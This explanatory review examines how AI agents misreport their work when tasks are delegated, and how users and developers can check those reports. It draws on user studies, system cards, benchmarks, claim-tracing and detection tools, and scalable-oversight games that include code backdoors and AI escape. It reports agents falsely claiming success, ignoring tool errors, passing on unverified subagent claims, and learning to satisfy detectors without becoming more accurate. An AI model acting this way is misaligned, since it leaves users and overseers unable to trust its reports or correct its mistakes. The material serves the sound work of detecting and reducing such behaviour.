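*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) studies delegation from the user's side. It defines a delegation failure as a case in which an agent acting for a user does not carry out the task in the way the user expects. Falsely reporting that a hard problem has been solved is a delegation failure under this definition, but trying and failing to solve it is not.

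A language model search of 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities found 4,367 posts describing at least one delegation failure, with 6,623 failures in total. The largest group, at 29.0%, concerned agents that wasted time or money or stopped too early. Another 26.8% involved departures from instructions or plans, and 17.3% involved misrepresentation, including agents misreporting their own actions (10.3% of all failures). One user discovered only later that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting otherwise.

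Reddit posts help identify the kinds of failure that users care about, but they don't show how common each one is. In Mittal and colleagues' survey of 73 experienced users, how often a type of failure appeared on Reddit had almost no relationship to how many participants had experienced it. Unprompted recall was also unreliable. Only about half of participants gave a specific example when asked to describe a failure. Of the 16 participants asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but none had mentioned it unprompted.

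Participants generally gave the highest seriousness ratings to the failures they expected to be hardest to notice. They considered misreported actions both serious and hard to notice. If they are right, studies based on complaints, such as Tang and colleagues', miss many of the false reports that matter most.

### What AI companies disclose

AI companies can study far more sessions than outside researchers, and they publish some of what they find in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The companies choose what to include and have an interest in looking good, so their admissions of fault are usually more credible than their claims of improvement.

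Internal reports and early measurements suggested that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them", according to the model's July 2026 card. Before publishing the card, Anthropic had another model, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft of the section on Opus 5's behaviour with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 pointed out that the draft did not cover how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and said it planned to study such settings in future.

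The card gives no rate for this behaviour, so it shows only that the problem occurs. It supports one possible explanation for the false reports in the delegation experiment by Smyth and colleagues, that an orchestrator passed on a subagent's false claim in good faith. The review also caught an omission, which Mythos 5 could see because it had the internal discussions as well as the draft.

People who tried Opus 5 before its release reported that it made overconfident claims, sometimes based on invented data, and often retracted them later. In its own measurements, Anthropic found that the model had become much better at disclosing bad or lazy work. Both could be true if Opus 5 admits to shortcuts more often but still overstates how sure it is of its answers.

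OpenAI has also found the problem in real use. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the unwanted behaviours in coding sessions.

The newer card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. This result comes from Anthropic's automated tests, so it does not establish the rate in everyday use. In the same tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. In a delegation chain, that could make it easier for one agent to persuade another that the user has approved something.

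### Why 2% and 80% can both be right

In OverclaimBench, agents gave misleading reports on 80% of incomplete reviews, while Transluce found severe overselling in about 2% of public sessions. These figures do not conflict, because they count different things out of different totals:

| Source | What was counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading reports | Incomplete reviews | 80% |
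| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading reports | All reviews | 55% |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with a false or unsupported claim | Sampled work reports | 37% |
| Transluce | Any overselling | Public sessions | 35% |
| Tang and colleagues | Misreported work | Episodes of developer objection | 23% |
| Transluce | Severe overselling | Public sessions | 1.8% |

The 80% figure excludes reviews in which agents opened every file, and including them lowers the rate to 55%. The 2% figure counts only severe cases, and including milder ones raises it to 35%. Most of the apparent conflict therefore comes from the choice of denominator and threshold.

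Task difficulty probably explains much of the remaining difference. Smyth and colleagues deliberately made their reviews long and demanding, whereas everyday sessions include many small jobs that an agent can easily finish, so it has no failure to hide. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) also suggests that overselling is more common, and more visible, on tasks that are very hard or whose results are difficult to check.

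The studies also used different models and methods. Smyth and colleagues could tell exactly which files an agent had opened, so they could detect omissions that Transluce's judge might miss. Transluce, however, counted a whole session if it contained even one oversold report, and a session can contain many reports.

Suppose agents carry out 1,000 jobs and leave 100 unfinished. They give users misleading reports on 80 of the unfinished jobs, and 20 of those cases are severe. Misleading reports then occur in 80% of unfinished jobs, or 8% of all jobs, and severe cases occur in 2% of all jobs.

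The rate per session is a good starting point for a company estimating how many serious incidents to expect. At the public rate, about 18 in 1,000 similar sessions would include severe overselling. OverclaimBench is more relevant to someone about to give an agent 500 files to review, because its tasks are much closer to that one.

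## Methods for checking AI agents' reports

Someone who asks an agent to review 500 files can test the result, compare the agent's report with the record of its work, or rely on a second agent that supervised the first. Developers can also try to train agents to report more honestly.

### Testing the final state

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test environment that scores agents mainly on what they changed rather than what they wrote. Its 507 office tasks include refunding part of an order, changing a hotel booking and giving an employee access to an internal program. The agent talks to a simulated customer or employee and uses tools to read and alter the company's records. Afterwards, a program compares the database with the state that the company's rules require. The attempt fails if a change is missing, a value is wrong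 or the agent made an unwanted extra change. In 30 of the tasks, the agent's final message must also meet set requirements.

Many failed attempts look successful. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failures by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had ended the conversation as if it were finished and had used at least one tool that changes records. In 67%, the last tool had also returned no error. Even if every successful attempt met all three conditions, 56% of the attempts that met them would have been failures. The share would be lower for the best models. If the same proportions held for Claude Opus 5, which succeeded two-thirds of the time, it would be about a quarter. These are not rates of false reports, because some agents may have ended by explaining what they could not do.

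In one case, an employee who could already read a program's data asked an agent for permission to edit the data. The tool returned an error, but the agent replied that it had updated the employee's access. Anyone reading the transcript could have seen the error. In another case, a customer asked for more time to pay an overdue $210 insurance bill. The insurer allowed such customers two payment arrangements a year, and this customer had already had two. The agent looked this up, granted a third and told the customer that the account now showed three. Every tool call worked and the report was true, so only a check against the insurer's rules could reveal the mistake.

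The main limitation is that somebody has to define the correct result in advance. Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", in which a principal keeps dividing a task until someone can verify the result of each part. This would suit transferring licence records better than designing a new database. It also leaves open whether the parts work together.

*Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) tests agents by comparing the final database with a correct one. Because a failed test does not show what went wrong, the paper also takes separate measurements from the record of the agents' messages and actions.

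### Tracing claims to the record

Reading a long transcript can take up much of the time that delegation saved. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that lets a reviewer follow links from a claim in the agent's final report back to the files and tests behind it. The tool copies the transcript while the agent works, and a program sorts it into messages, commands and results. A language model then groups these into steps and links them, for example by marking that a command produced a file or that a test checked a change.

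In one demonstration, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks, and finished by reporting a passing test run. The links distinguished an earlier run, which tested the function's main behaviour, from a later run, which tested a repair the agent had made after the first. A reviewer could then see how much each run covered.

Kim and colleagues demonstrated the tool on two tasks but did not measure whether it helps reviewers catch false claims. The links are a model's interpretation and can be wrong, so reviewers need to check them too, and the tool keeps the original records available beside them for this purpose.

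FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built after studying coding agents' false claims, does the comparison itself. It gives GPT-6 Astra a report, the record of the preceding work and guidance based on the kinds of false claim they had found. The model judges whether the record supports each claim and cites its evidence. Yang and colleagues compared this with simply asking the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 real reports, and the published rates imply roughly these numbers:

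| Method | False or unsupported claims caught, of about 480 | Sound claims wrongly flagged, of about 1,870 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 290 (60%) | 80 (4%) |
| FaithDetector | 420 (87%) | 40 (2%) |

One agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down, but the program had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector flagged this error, which the simple question missed. But FaithDetector was sometimes too strict. When an agent claimed that an installation command had created a file, FaithDetector rejected the claim because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards, even though the command normally creates it.

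These results may overstate how well the detector works, because its developers also labelled the claims, and they acknowledge that their labels may share its errors. All the reports came from public software projects, so the detector may do worse elsewhere.

The AI checker in *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) raised false alarms much more often. It compared 2,335 claims from three fact-checking collections with the evidence supplied for each. It flagged 89% of the claims with contradictory, missing or mixed evidence, but also 33% of the well-supported ones. Most claims in the test had a problem, so false alarms made up a smaller share of the warnings than they would in practice. If only 100 of 1,000 claims were bad, the checker would flag about 89 of them and 295 sound ones, so over three-quarters of its warnings would be mistaken. At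 FaithDetector's rates, about a fifth of the warnings would be mistaken.

A checker that issues too many warnings can become ineffective. Tomašev and colleagues caution that people who are often asked to check something may start approving requests without looking.

A detector that examines claims can also miss what a report leaves out. About a third of OverclaimBench's misleading reports, for example, omitted files the agent hadn't read. To catch an omission, the detector needs a list of what the agent was supposed to do.

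Agents could make all these checks easier by attaching evidence to each claim. In one session, an agent ran a program that looks for faults in code, kept only the line of output showing that the program had checked 236 files, and reported "All clean." If the agent had included that line with its claim, the user could have seen that the line confirmed only that the check had run. Yang and colleagues recommend that agents accompany each claim of success with the version tested, the test conditions and anything still unverified. They have not yet tested whether such reports help people make better decisions.

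### Checking a supervisor

An agent at the top of a chain often cannot see the work at the bottom. Tomašev and colleagues propose that it check how well the agent in between supervises that work. Suppose agent A is responsible for the licence database, B moves the records for A, and B asks C to test those from before 1990. The proposal would work as follows:

1. C tests the records and sends B the results with supporting evidence.
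2. B checks C's work and signs a statement about it, for example that C completed the tests to a certain standard.
3. B finishes the transfer and sends A the database together with the signed statement.
4. A checks B's own work directly, then uses the statement to check that B verified C's.

A has to trust B at the second step. The digital signature proves that B wrote the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't prove that the old records can be opened. A may be unable to check this itself because it has no agreement with C, because the data are confidential, or because B does not want to reveal its supplier.

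Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify B's monitoring methods. A would then rely partly on the certifier, and the certificate would show that B has a sound method, not that B used it this time. The pollution auditors in Gujarat were certified, but many still filed false reports. Step 2 is also easy to skip. Anthropic noted that Claude Opus 5 could pass on its subagents' claims without verifying them.

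The proposal also makes B responsible for C's mistakes. If A suffers a loss because of C's work, A claims compensation from B, and B claims it from C. B may also have to deposit money in advance, which it loses if A successfully challenges the work. In a long chain, an agent might have to accept full responsibility for everyone below it or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. Tomašev and colleagues do not test this design.

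A could depend less on B by opening some of the old records itself. If one in ten of the records C approved does not open, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one such record. To do this, A needs access to the database or a third party who has it.

### Whether another layer of supervision helps

Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, tested one part of a supervisor's job, the power to send work back. Teams of five AI agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager) wrote market reports on 43 laptops, using technical specifications and customer reviews. Two teams reported on each laptop: a hierarchical team, whose manager could order up to two revisions, and a flat team, whose manager could only comment. Both teams used the same models in the same roles, with the same tools and data.

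The manager's authority did not improve the reports' quality. Five AI judges rated usefulness on a five-point scale, giving the flat teams' reports an average of 4.72 and the hierarchical teams' reports 4.62. They also rated the flat teams' writing as slightly clearer. Of the 86 reports, 85 stated every listed specification correctly. The hierarchical teams used 51.5% more tokens.

The difference appeared during revision. Before their managers intervened, the hierarchical teams' drafts were much like the flat teams' reports. When told to revise, the writer typically kept 88% of the draft and added hedges such as "may" and "could". The hedges might have made the reports more honest, since doubts are easily lost when reports are passed along, but counting hedges doesn't show whether they reflect justified caution or evasion.

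The evidence that revision made the reports worse is weaker than the evidence that it did not help. The judges' scores differed only slightly, and two people who compared 20 pairs of reports preferred the flat team's report in 21 of 39 choices, which is close to chance. Both kinds of team had a manager, so the experiment does not show that managers are useless. Both also had a critic that could check claims against the product data.

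Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager's authority helps when the manager can verify the work and does harm when the manager can only give an opinion. Their experiment did not test the first claim, because the specifications that a manager could have verified were already correct. But the idea fits Bu and colleagues' finding that an inspecting agent helped only if it could see the original problem.

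Supervision is harder when the supervisor is less capable than the agent it supervises. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had AI models play four games in which a guard tried to stop an opponent from getting away with something. For example, one model hid a flaw in a program and another inspected the code. Engels and colleagues rated the models' skill with Elo scores, a system from chess. A guard rated *d* points below its opponent wins with probability

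1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

A guard 400 points behind therefore wins about one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues used the results to estimate how well nested oversight would work. In this arrangement, a trusted weak model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. For a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first guard and the final model, these were the estimated rates of success:

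| Game | Guard's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two opposing models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden traitor in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the final model is 500 points above the first guard in general ability, but guards have a 200-point advantage in the game. With no model in between, the guard is 300 points behind and succeeds 15% of the time. With one intermediate model halfway, each guard is only 50 points behind and succeeds 43% of the time, so both succeed 18% of the time. With two intermediate models, each guard succeeds 55% of the time, but all three succeed only 16% of the time, which undoes most of the gain from adding the first. If guards had no advantage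 in the game, even one intermediate model would make things worse.

These rates are probably too pessimistic for ordinary status reports, because the opponents were told to defeat the guard. The games were also simpler than real work, and the models are now old. Debate did best, which suggests that a weak supervisor may gain more from hearing two agents argue opposite sides than from adding another layer of supervision. This works only if the two agents do not collude to mislead the supervisor.

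### Training agents to report honestly

If graders reward false claims of success, a developer can try rewarding admissions of failure. After o3's false claims, OpenAI rewarded later models for admitting that they could not complete impossible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in most of the OverclaimBench reviews they left incomplete. This may be because those reviews were long but feasible, and a model may learn to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it stopped early.

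Punishing a model for admitting a shortcut could teach it to hide shortcuts rather than avoid them. Some staff on the US state computer projects likewise became more guarded under scrutiny they thought was unfair.

Developers can also reward an agent for its results and ignore its report. Li and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.8-27B with rewards that depended on ThinkingBox's final checks, and its success rate rose from 52% to 61%. An agent trained this way gains little by overstating its work, but it usually gains nothing by admitting a failure either. The higher success rate shows that the model did more tasks correctly, but it doesn't show that the model reported more honestly on the others.

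Yang and colleagues recommend scoring the work and the report separately. They suggest testing a grader with three reports on the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. The grader should give all three the same score for the work and give the accurate one the highest score for reporting. The cautious report is important because a grader that only penalises false claims rewards agents for leaving things out.

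A detector such as FaithDetector could provide the reporting score, but a model might learn to satisfy the detector without becoming more honest. Yang and colleagues cite a model that was trained to predict the output of software tools and learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. Its scores from an AI judge rose, but its predictions became no more accurate. It therefore seems sensible to measure the results of such training with a check that was not used in it.

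### Which human methods carry over

Of the methods used in human hierarchies, independent checking carries over best to AI agents, because it works regardless of why a report is wrong. Opening a sample of old licence records can expose a false report whether the agent was careless or deceptive. Repeating a check is also easier with software, because a second agent can often test an exact copy of the database, whereas a factory's emissions may change between inspectors' visits.

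A fresh copy of the same model is not a fully independent checker. GPT-6 Astra tried each of the 507 ThinkingBox tasks 20 times and failed every attempt on 147 of them. On tasks like these, a second copy would probably fail too, so its agreement with the first would be weak confirmation. A different model may make different mistakes, and a direct test of the database avoids relying on a model's judgement.

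Findings about career incentives are harder to apply to AI agents. People often hide bad news to protect their chances of promotion, and Levitt and Snyder's model shows how a principal can pay them to give early warnings. An AI agent started for a single task has no chance of promotion to protect and no use for a bonus. The closest equivalent to a bonus is the score it received in training. A developer could therefore reward early warnings during training, but a principal who uses the finished model usually cannot.

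Penalties may not work well either. The formula for deterring false reports assumes that the agent compares the gain from lying with the loss if caught. The deposits that Tomašev and colleagues propose might influence the company that runs an agent, but there is little reason to expect the agent itself to care about the money. Threats can have some effect, but in Vaid's experiments most agents still copied a cheat after reading that an audit had penalised it.

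This affects how many reports a principal should check. In the earlier example with human workers, checking a random 20% was enough to make every lie unprofitable. If an AI agent does not respond to the risk of being caught, the same checks will find only about 20% of its false reports and prevent none of the others. The principal can use the sample to estimate how often the agent is wrong, but should check every report that would cause serious harm if false.
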